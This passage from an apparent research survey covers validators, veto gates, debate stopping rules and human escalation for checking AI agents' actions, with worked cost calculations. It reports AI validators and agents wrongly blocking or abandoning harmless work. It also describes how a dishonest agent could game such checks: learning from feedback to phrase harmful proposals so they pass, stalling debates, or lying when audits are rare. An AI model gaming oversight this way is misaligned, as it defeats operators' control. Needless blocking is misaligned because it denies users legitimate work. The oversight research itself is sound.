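C stands for correct proposals, V for violations and U for proposals that are permitted but not the best. Each π is the share of proposals of that kind, and each δ is the effect from the table. If Δ is positive, the gate leads to the best decision more often than broad authority does.

Suppose Mistral reviews project choices, and 60% of the proposals are correct, 10% break a rule and 30% could be better. Then Δ = 0.6 × 40.6 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.3 × 87.5, or about −2 points, so broad authority does slightly better. If 80% are correct and 10% could be better, Δ is about +24 points. Among proposals that break no rule, the gate does better when more than 68% are correct. On the map tasks, that threshold is 7% for Mistral and 2% for Qwen.

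An operator seldom knows these shares. When Ali had the models write their own proposals for the map tasks, only 8 of Qwen's 96 and 4 of Mistral's were correct, though another prompt could have produced a very different mix. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but an operator could multiply each term by a weight for how serious that mistake is. If breaking a rule is much worse than missing the best option, the gate may be the better choice even when Δ is negative. The gate raised the share of decisions that obeyed the rules by 1.0 to 28.5 points, because broad reviewers sometimes replaced a permitted proposal with a forbidden one.

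In a debate over an action, the same gate would let the judge block a proposal only if the critic pointed to a violation that the judge could verify. In the PocketOS case, the critic could cite the record showing that the volume held live data, but a general warning about deletions wouldn't be enough. The effects may differ in size, though, because Ali's tasks always ended with one of seven actions, whereas a blocked agent may end up doing nothing.

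### How doubt turns into refusal

Limits on repeated proposals can also block good work. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 computer tasks that it could complete either safely or carelessly. In one, it had to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history without deleting anything else. A validator reviewed each action and explained every block. If it blocked three proposals in a row for the same step, the task ended and counted as a failure.

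The agent completed 28 tasks safely with the validator and 28 without it. The validator made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, which cut unsafe completions from 17 to 15. It also stopped one run that would have succeeded, so the number of safe completions did not change. The limit of three proposals ended both of the stopped runs, but two runs are too few to show whether it stops good or bad runs more often.

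The effect of a limit on retries depends on whether the validator repeats its mistakes. Suppose a validator wrongly blocks 20% of good proposals, a task has 20 steps, and the agent gets three tries at each step. If the tries are independent, all three fail on 0.8% of steps, and the agent fails about 15% of its tasks. If the validator makes the same mistake every time, the extra tries don't help, and the agent fails 99% of its tasks. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a system without retries, in which the first block ends the run. Errors and timeouts in the checker also count as blocks, so a slow checker can end a harmless task.

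Adding validators makes false blocks more likely if each one has a veto. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, simulated a panel of five validators that reviews software tasks. Four were right 70% of the time, and the fifth always blocked. The panel refused every good task under all four voting rules tested, because the system applies a veto before it counts votes. A validator that always approves is much less harmful. If approval has to be unanimous, a panel in which three of the five validators approve everything still lets through only 2.2% of bad tasks.

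A single validator can also block good proposals if it has to reject them whenever a check is inconclusive. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tests this rule with two language models, a trader that proposes deals and a risk manager that approves or rejects them. The deals were close to the risk limits but always within them, so every rejection was a mistake. When the trader gave no reasons, the risk manager approved about 9% of these deals if it never audited and none if it always did. More auditing led to more rejections because the proposals contained nothing to audit.

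The trader then added a few claims that the risk manager could check, such as that the deal was a hedge and within the limit. The approval rate for the borderline deals rose above 96%, and at most about 1% of approvals were bad.

This shows that checkable claims can help an honest proponent, but it is weaker evidence that they stop a dishonest one. Bańka and Chudziak also calculate how likely a trader must be to get caught for lying to bring no expected gain. If the trader gains V from a bad approval and loses L when caught, and lying takes no more effort than honesty, that chance must be at least V ÷ (V + L). In their hardest test, V was 2 and L was 1, so the chance had to be at least two thirds. The risk manager audited only 30% of deals, so the trader should have gained from lying, but only 0.4% of approvals were bad, probably because the trader wasn't trying very hard to cheat.

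### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to make the validator less sensitive, but this lets more harmful actions through. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), settings that flagged no harmless actions missed 62.5% of unauthorised actions with one model and 75% with another.

Requiring evidence is more selective, although it doesn't catch dangers that the rule leaves out. What happens to a doubtful proposal depends on who has to provide the evidence. Ali's gate requires it from the reviewer, so a doubtful proposal goes ahead. This suits actions that are easy to undo and whose dangers are easy to document. Bańka and Chudziak require it from the proposer, so a doubtful proposal fails. This suits actions like deleting a database, but it blocks good proposals when the agent can't prove they are safe or fills in a form incorrectly.

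Better evidence of what the user authorised should prevent some common mistakes. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false alarms from a validator and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Giving a validator more information of any kind has mixed effects. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), adding a robot's camera image to the text lowered one validator's false alarms from 27% to 18%. The paper attributes the drop to a weaker safety signal, which also lets attacks through.

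Specific feedback lets the agent revise a proposal instead of giving up on it. Prifti and colleagues tested this on real software bugs. A validator sent a fix back if it changed too much code, and the agent had up to four attempts. In the largest test, with 191 bugs, the agent fixed 67% with this process and 50% without it; in a second round of scoring, the figures were 61% and 50%. Giving the agent the same advice in its instructions made no difference.

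But feedback helps only if the agent can use it. A weaker model used up all four attempts on nearly half of the tasks, and the process had no clear benefit. This seems to conflict with the chemical plant results, where the smallest model gained the most from rule checks. The reason may be that an agent running the plant can choose "start the spare pump" from a short menu, whereas an agent fixing a bug has to work out the fix itself. Some agents also stop trying after a block. *AgentGuard* (2026) reported 129 cases in which its guardrails made a coding agent's behaviour safer, but in 55 runs the agent left harmless work undone.

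Feedback also takes time and computation. Over the 20 plant scenarios, GPT-5 nano used about 0.9 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) without a validator and 4.8 million with rule checks. An agent with bad intentions can also learn from the feedback how to word a harmful proposal so that it passes.

Escalation is useful when the validator can't tell whether it is making a mistake. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a call that still fails after several rounds of feedback stays blocked, but a person gets an alert with the full history. *TACT-Bench* (2026) gives an idea of how much of that person's time this might take. Its stricter validator blocked 374 calls in 1,242 harmless sessions, including 322 that the user had authorised. It later allowed 175 of those 322, after a step such as asking the user to confirm, but never approved the other 147. Those 147 calls came from 101 sessions,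 100 of which failed. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 147 calls, the total would be about 12 hours, or 36 seconds for each of the 1,242 sessions. That seems worthwhile, though the plant with the failed pump would need somebody on duty who could answer within minutes.

Models may not escalate proposals on their own. In another test, Ali let the reviewers keep a proposal, replace it or escalate it. Neither model escalated any proposals in 144 reviews. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse options. A fixed trigger, such as a third rejection, is therefore safer than letting the model decide when to escalate. Ali suggests combining the remedies, so that a reviewer could overrule a proposal alone if it had proof of a violation, but would have to refer other objections to a person or another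 vote. Nobody has tested this combination in Ali's setting.

### The case for strictness

Prifti and colleagues defend the veto even though one bad validator can halt all work. When a validator wrongly blocks a task, the system records which one did it and why, and a person can correct the mistake with one decision, but a wrongly approved task goes out without anybody noticing. To limit the damage from a bad validator, they suggest letting new validators only issue warnings at first and watching for any that block unusually often.

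Their failure model shows how much strict validators reduce unnoticed faults. Suppose an agent's work is faulty 10% of the time, and three validators each miss 20% of faults. If the validators share a blind spot in 30% of cases and are otherwise independent, all three miss a fault with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³, or about 6.6%. The share of work that goes out with an unnoticed fault then falls from 10% to about 0.7%. If one repair in ten fails, another 0.9% of the work stops and waits for a person.

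That calculation leaves out the good work the validators block, which Prifti and colleagues simulate separately. They also point out that automated benchmarks usually score a halted task as a failure. A strict validator can therefore look useless on a benchmark even if its operator would much prefer a halted task to a hidden fault.

False blocks aren't always as visible as this defence requires, because a record of the block doesn't show how the action would have turned out. A person who has to review hundreds of blocks may also get tired and start approving bad proposals. And not everyone can recover from a false block, since the plant will already have shut down by the time somebody reads the log.

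How strict a validator should be depends on the cost of allowing a harmful action and the cost of blocking a good one. Suppose 5 of 10,000 proposals are harmful, and a stricter setting catches one more of them but blocks another 5% of the good ones, about 500. The stricter setting is worth it if the harmful action would cost more than the 500 false blocks. If each false block takes $5 of a reviewer's time, the total is $2,500, far less than the cost of losing a customer database. If each one stops a plant and costs $20,000, the harmful action would have to cost more than $10 million.

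## Stopping rules and what happens when time runs out

If a debate reaches its limit without a verdict, the best default for the proposal also depends on how bad a false approval and a false block would each be, and partly on why the judge couldn't decide. The debaters may have needed another round, the deciding evidence may have been missing, or one side may have been stalling.

### Why debates run out

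A fixed limit on rounds can stop a debate too early. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 graduate-level science questions. Their agreement and accuracy rose over the first few rounds and had mostly levelled off by the fourth. A limit of one or two rounds would have cut off disagreements that more discussion could settle, while a limit of ten would mostly have added computation. A stopping rule can also depend on what the debaters are doing. *HCP-MAD* (2026) ends a discussion when two models keep swapping answers, each adopting the position the other has just given up.

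More rounds of debate can't help if the debaters lack the evidence needed to decide. Suppose an agent wants to turn on a memory setting on all of a company's 100 servers because the servers that already use it crash less. Last month, 6 of the 60 servers with the setting crashed (10%), compared with 10 of the 40 without it (25%). The proponent credits the setting. The critic replies that engineers turned it on first on the newest machines.

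If every server had used the setting, the 6 crashes would still have happened, and anywhere from none to all of the other 40 servers might have crashed, for a total of 6 to 46. If no server had used it, the total would have been between 10 and 70. The setting could therefore have prevented as many as 64 crashes or caused as many as 36. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) state that if all the evidence is observational, a debate of any length can't support a firmer conclusion about an action's effect than a range like this one. The debaters can narrow the range only by finding new evidence or agreeing on an assumption, for example that the two groups of servers were otherwise alike. Turning the setting on for ten servers chosen at random would help more than another round of debate.

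TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence) is a proposed format for recording the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. In TRACE, a useful "defer" verdict names the evidence that would most reduce the uncertainty. Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. A forecasting model predicts that a route will work, but its own reliability scores show that the prediction has little basis. The system puts the plan on hold, sends a drone to look, and then approves a different route.

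A debater may also benefit from leaving the debate unfinished. If the system blocks unresolved proposals, a critic with a weak case can get a proposal blocked by raising objections until the rounds run out. If the system allows unresolved proposals, the proponent has a reason to stall instead.

Blockchain designers have dealt with this problem for years. Some systems process transactions outside the main Ethereum network and post the results there, where others can dispute them step by step. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) explains that a party that misses a required move drops out. An attacker could therefore win by keeping an honest party's messages off the network, so the major systems allow roughly seven days for a challenge, which delays every disputed result.

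*Dave* (2024), a dispute protocol for such systems, uses a chess clock. Each side gets a total time budget, and its clock runs only when it has to move. Suppose a debate over an action allows five minutes per statement, to cover a brief outage, and each side makes ten statements. A stalling debater could use 50 minutes, but only ten with a chess clock that gives each side ten minutes in total.

A debate with a time limit also needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. If the system automatically approved an action when the critic was silent, anyone who could crash the critic or cut its connection could get a harmful action through. The system should therefore escalate or block the action when the critic doesn't respond, even though this gives a dishonest critic some reason to stay silent.

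### Rejecting the proposal or taking the first answer

Published protocols differ on what happens when debate reaches its limit. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a protocol, SECP, that rejects a proposal if no round ends in acceptance. Six AI evaluators score the proposal over a limited number of rounds, and the support required for acceptance can fall from one round to the next. An objection counts only if it identifies a specific fault that others can check. It then blocks the proposal until the evaluator who raised it withdraws it or acknowledges a rebuttal.

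The evaluators reviewed six designs for a system that lets a network of computers agree even when some of them malfunction or send false information. All six met the basic requirements. The group accepted none when every evaluator had a veto, and all six when the researchers averaged the scores. Under SECP, the group accepted two, and then three after the evaluators revised SECP's settings. The researchers ran each rule only once and present the result as a demonstration. The result also doesn't show how often SECP leads to mistakes, because a design can meet the basic requirements and still not be worth accepting.

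SECP would need changes before it could vet actions. It rejects any design that another matches on every score and beats on at least one. That makes sense for choosing among competing designs, but a safe backup shouldn't be rejected because another action scored higher. The rule on objections also lets a critic win just by never acknowledging the rebuttal.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the opposite default. Three models discuss a question for up to five rounds, and if their votes are still tied, the system adopts the first model's solution. In a debate over an action, the proponent normally speaks first, so this default would approve every unresolved proposal.

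How often the default applied depended heavily on how the models voted. On a general knowledge test, 0.2% of discussions reached the fifth and last round when each model had one vote, and 2.7% did when all the models had to agree. When models could approve as many answers as they liked, 59% of discussions ended without a decision, because the models tended to approve everything and the answers tied. The questions were the same under each rule, so harder questions or missing evidence can't explain the difference. An operator who sees many unresolved debates should check the voting rule before adding rounds.

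### What each default costs

Suppose agents make 10,000 proposals, of which 2% are harmful. Suppose also that 10% of debates end unresolved, for harmful and harmless proposals alike, and that in the rest the judge approves 10% of harmful proposals and blocks 5% of harmless ones.

The judge reaches a verdict on 180 of the 200 harmful proposals and wrongly approves 18. It reaches a verdict on 8,820 of the 9,800 harmless ones and wrongly blocks 441. The default applies to the remaining 20 harmful and 980 harmless proposals. The last row of the table assumes that human reviewers make errors at the same rates as the judge and spend five minutes on each case.

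| Default | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | 18 | 1,421 | None |
| Allow | 38 | 441 | None |
| Escalate | 20 | 490 | 83 hours |

Blocking stops 20 more harmful actions than allowing does, but it also causes 980 needless stops. It is therefore the better default if a harmful action does more than 49 times as much damage as a needless stop. For example, if a needless stop wastes $5 of somebody's time, blocking is better when a harmful action costs more than $245.

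This threshold depends only on the mix of unresolved proposals, not on the judge's error rates, which apply only to the debates it resolves. If harmful proposals were about three times as likely as harmless ones to go unresolved, perhaps because their dangers are hard to establish, the 1,000 unresolved cases might include 60 harmful ones. The threshold would then fall to about 16. Allowing unresolved proposals by default could itself cause this imbalance, because a dishonest agent would have a reason to prolong debates it expected to lose.

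The calculation assumes that all needless stops are equally harmful, but in the chemical plant with the failed pump, doing nothing led to a shutdown. An operator can set different defaults for different actions. For example, if the debate is unresolved, a deletion that the company can undo within 48 hours might go ahead, while a permanent one waits.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

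A debate with a fixed number of rounds uses as much computation on an easy question as on a hard one. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, May 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting data. Morandi's debates, like most in the rest of this section, are discussions aimed at agreement, with no assigned critic.

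After each round, a judge model scores how far the models agree, from 0 to 1. The method compares how likely that score is in a debate that has reached a useful agreement with how likely it is in one that hasn't. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the evidence ratio. Morandi estimates both likelihoods from practice debates. The method multiplies the ratios from successive rounds and stops when the product crosses one of two thresholds:

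upper threshold = (1 − β) ÷ α

lower threshold = β ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the accepted chance of stopping for an agreement that isn't useful, and β is the accepted chance of giving up on one that is. If both are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 has a ratio of about 111, so the debate ends after one round. A score of 0.65 has a ratio of about 4.5, so the debate ends after two such rounds, when the product reaches about 20. A score of 0.20 has a ratio of about 1/51, so the debate ends without consensus. If the product is still between the thresholds after eight rounds, the system returns its best answer and marks it as capped.

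For proposed actions, an operator could use separate thresholds for approving and refusing. Reducing α to 0.1% while keeping β at 5% raises the upper threshold to 950 and barely changes the lower one. At a score of 0.65, an approval would then take five rounds instead of two, and a refusal would take about as long as before. Chang and Chang likewise suggest setting the thresholds according to the costs of the two errors. However, a stricter threshold would leave more debates unresolved at the limit, so the default would apply more often.

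Morandi tested the method with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of 200 questions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the method stopped the debate after an average of 1.01 rounds and used about 4 model calls per problem, compared with 15 for a fixed five-round debate. Accuracy was 97% with early stopping and 99% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The method saved no calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of the questions and used 32 calls per question, about twice as many as the fixed debate, for roughly the same accuracy (94.2% against 93.8%). The models agreed with one another whether they were right or wrong. In the practice debates, the average score was 0.93 when the answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so the evidence ratio stayed close to 1. If the same thing happened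 in a check on actions, nearly every case would reach the round limit and get the default decision.

Morandi argues that the practice debates give an operator advance warning of this failure, but there were only 40 of them for each test. At the models' accuracy, 40 arithmetic problems would include about one wrong answer, and 40 MMLU questions two or three, so an operator would have very few examples of what a mistaken debate looks like.

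A vote among three models without debate was also about as accurate, with 99.0% on the arithmetic and 94.4% on MMLU. The savings on arithmetic therefore came from stopping unnecessary debates. Morandi didn't test models that pretend to agree. With an assigned critic, the method would need a different score, such as the judge's confidence, because a critic that never concedes would keep the agreement score low even if the proposal was good.

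### Acting or deferring

Researchers at Amazon Web Services and other companies have tested two ways of deciding whether to act on the result of a discussion or defer to a person. In both, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds, and the system averages the probabilities they give each answer.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, here 95%. They first run the discussion on questions with known answers and record the average probability the models gave to each right answer. They then set a threshold that about 95% of those probabilities reach. For a new question, the system keeps every answer whose average probability reaches the threshold. If only one answer remains, the system acts on it. If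 several remain, a person receives them as a shortlist, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

On mathematics questions, an answer needed a probability of at least 26% to stay in the set after the last round, and the average set contained 1.01 answers. On law questions, the models were so often confident and wrong that this threshold fell to 0.3%. The average set then contained 6.9 of the ten answers, which gives a reviewer little help.

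The guarantee holds only if new questions are of the same kind as the practice ones and the round is chosen in advance. It doesn't apply if the system acts at the first round that leaves one answer, which is how Wang and colleagues tested the system. The guarantee applies to the set of answers as a whole, so when only one answer remains, that answer may be right less than 95% of the time.

Their results show why agreement alone is a poor reason to act. The three models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (24%) they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Across all 4,158 questions, the models gave 586 unanimous wrong answers after the last round. The conformal sets flagged 82% of these for review, along with 32% of the unanimous right answers. In mathematics, they flagged only 4 of 35 unanimous wrong answers. A simple cut-off on the average probability caught nearly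 as many mistakes overall, about 80%, so the main advantages of the conformal method are its guarantee and its shortlist.

Both advantages shrink when the only choices are to approve or block. A shortlist containing both verdicts gives the reviewer no new information. The guarantee also averages over all proposals, so it would have to hold separately for harmful ones, like the error limit in the safety case. That requires a large collection of proposals known to be harmful.

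The second method comes from *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The operator sets a budget, which is the largest acceptable share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. After each round, the system reduces the discussion to two numbers: the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 practice discussions with the most similar numbers and calculates how often the leading answer was right. It then subtracts one margin for differences between those cases and the new one, and another for chance. If the result is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise it runs another round, or defers if it has already run four.

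The researchers set aside 3 percentage points of the budget for the possibility that the practice cases mislead and 2 for information lost by reducing a discussion to two numbers. The rest is the risk they accept on each action. With a 15% budget, that is 10%, so the system acts only when its cautious estimate of being right is at least 90%.

The guarantee assumes that practice cases and new ones are interchangeable, and that the system uses only what is available by the current round. It also assumes that the margin for differences is large enough, and that the two numbers don't make an answer look more than 2 percentage points safer than it is. The researchers' checks can expose failures of the last two assumptions but can't prove that either one holds.

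The table compares the two methods. For the conformal method, accuracy leaves out answers that the system first settled on in the last round.

| Questions | Method | Deferred | Right when it acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Conformal | 2% | 94.6% |
| Law | Conformal | 94% | 90.0% |
| Logical reasoning | Conformal | 74% | 89.2% |
| Logical reasoning | Budget | 72% | 88.9% |
| Graduate science | Conformal | 65% | 91.7% |
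| Graduate science | Budget | 47% | 82.5% |
| Mixed hard reasoning | Budget | 16% | 96.4% |

On the four tests where the budget method worked as intended, it deferred 16% to 72% of cases and used only 9% to 12% of its budget. This low use is weak evidence of safety because the budgets were large. On the logical reasoning questions, the budget allowed wrong actions in 31% of cases, while the models' final answers were wrong in only about 24%, so a system that acted on every final answer would also have stayed within the budget. The same is true of the other three tests. On a set of murder mysteries, the method acted in only two of ten trials, even with a budget of 76%. Wang and colleagues regard such a large budget as a sign of too little practice data and consider it unsuitable for real use.

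A small budget requires an enormous number of past cases. The margin for chance is

√(ln(12 ÷ δ) ÷ 2k)

where k is the number of similar cases, δ is the part of the budget set aside for misleading practice cases, and 12 is the number of combinations of rounds and group sizes. With 512 cases and δ = 3%, the margin is 7.6 points. Even if all 512 had been right, the system could not act on a budget below about 12.6%. For a budget of 1%, split into 0.3% for misleading cases, 0.2% for lost information and 0.5% for the remaining risk, it would need about 166,000 similar past cases, all of them right. Few operators have that many past deletions with known outcomes.

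The researchers also tuned a simple probability cut-off to act as often as the budget method, and the two methods' accuracy differed by less than half a point. The budget method has the advantage of fixing the operating point before use, but the simple cut-off may do nearly as well for an operator with good records of past proposals.

### Whether to debate at all

Chang and Chang would hold a debate only if a warning sign, the stakes and the budget together justify it. A warning sign might be a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, such as the claim that the memory setting will prevent crashes. In the PocketOS case, it might be a command that deletes a volume without naming its environment. The stakes there would be the permanent loss of data, and a 30-second debate would fit almost any budget. Under TRACE, the system can't treat a decision as approved if its record is incomplete or the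 deciding evidence is unavailable.

Nobody has tested the rule. It requires a warning sign as well as high stakes, so an irreversible action that looks routine would get no debate. Letting very high stakes justify a debate on their own would be safer.

Tests on other tasks support debating only some cases. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) had models classify how the statements in an argument relate to one another. When the system debated only the 14% of cases in which a first model was unsure, the debates corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong. When it debated all 2,407 cases, they corrected 249 and made 236 wrong. *iMAD* (2025) reports that up to 95.9% of its decisions about whether to debate were beneficial, although most of these left a correct answer alone.

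It is harder to predict which debates will help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to do this by measuring disagreement among three initial answers. With one model, 31 of the 47 debates that improved an answer started with little or no disagreement, and 36% of the 47 started with unanimous answers. Debating only contested proposals would have missed most of the useful debates.

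Disagreement is an even worse signal after a debate. In tests of whether code was correct, *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round removed most of the disagreement, and that much of the disagreement disappeared even when the models reconsidered without seeing one another's answers. Later rounds accounted for only 7% of the drop. An operator who wants to use disagreement to decide what to escalate should therefore record it before the debate starts.

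### When reviewers run out of time

Escalating unresolved debates to human reviewers moves the time limit from the judge to the reviewers. Suppose the 10,000 proposals in the worked example arrive in one day, and three reviewers have six hours each. At five minutes a case, they can handle 216 of the 1,000 unresolved debates. The system needs a second default for the other 784. If it blocks them, about 18 harmful actions still get through, and the number of harmless actions blocked rises from the 490 in the table to about 1,220. If it lets them wait and proposals keep arriving at the same rate, the backlog grows by 784 cases a day.

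If the reviewers tried to get through all 1,000, they would have about 65 seconds for each, and approval fatigue would probably set in. In tests for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), safety was highest when the system escalated only some of the actions. Even careful reviewers won't always agree on which actions are risky. When people labelled 125 actions by hand, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

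A more accurate system can still overload its reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a low rate of false alarms can fill the review queue when nearly all actions are harmless. In the worked example, 980 of the 1,000 escalated proposals are harmless, or about 49 for every harmful one.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long cases wait and how many planted errors reviewers catch. When the workload exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes responding to a large number of escalations by either narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's powers reduces the number of cases, but adding a second approver doubles the work when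 reviewers are already short of time.

An operator could also keep some cases out of the queue. If the debate failed because a fact was missing, a database query or a small trial may supply it. If one side was stalling, the system can rerun the debate with a separate time limit for each side. Reviewers would then have more time for proposals that depend on the owner's preferences, such as whether a faster database is worth a 2% chance of an outage.
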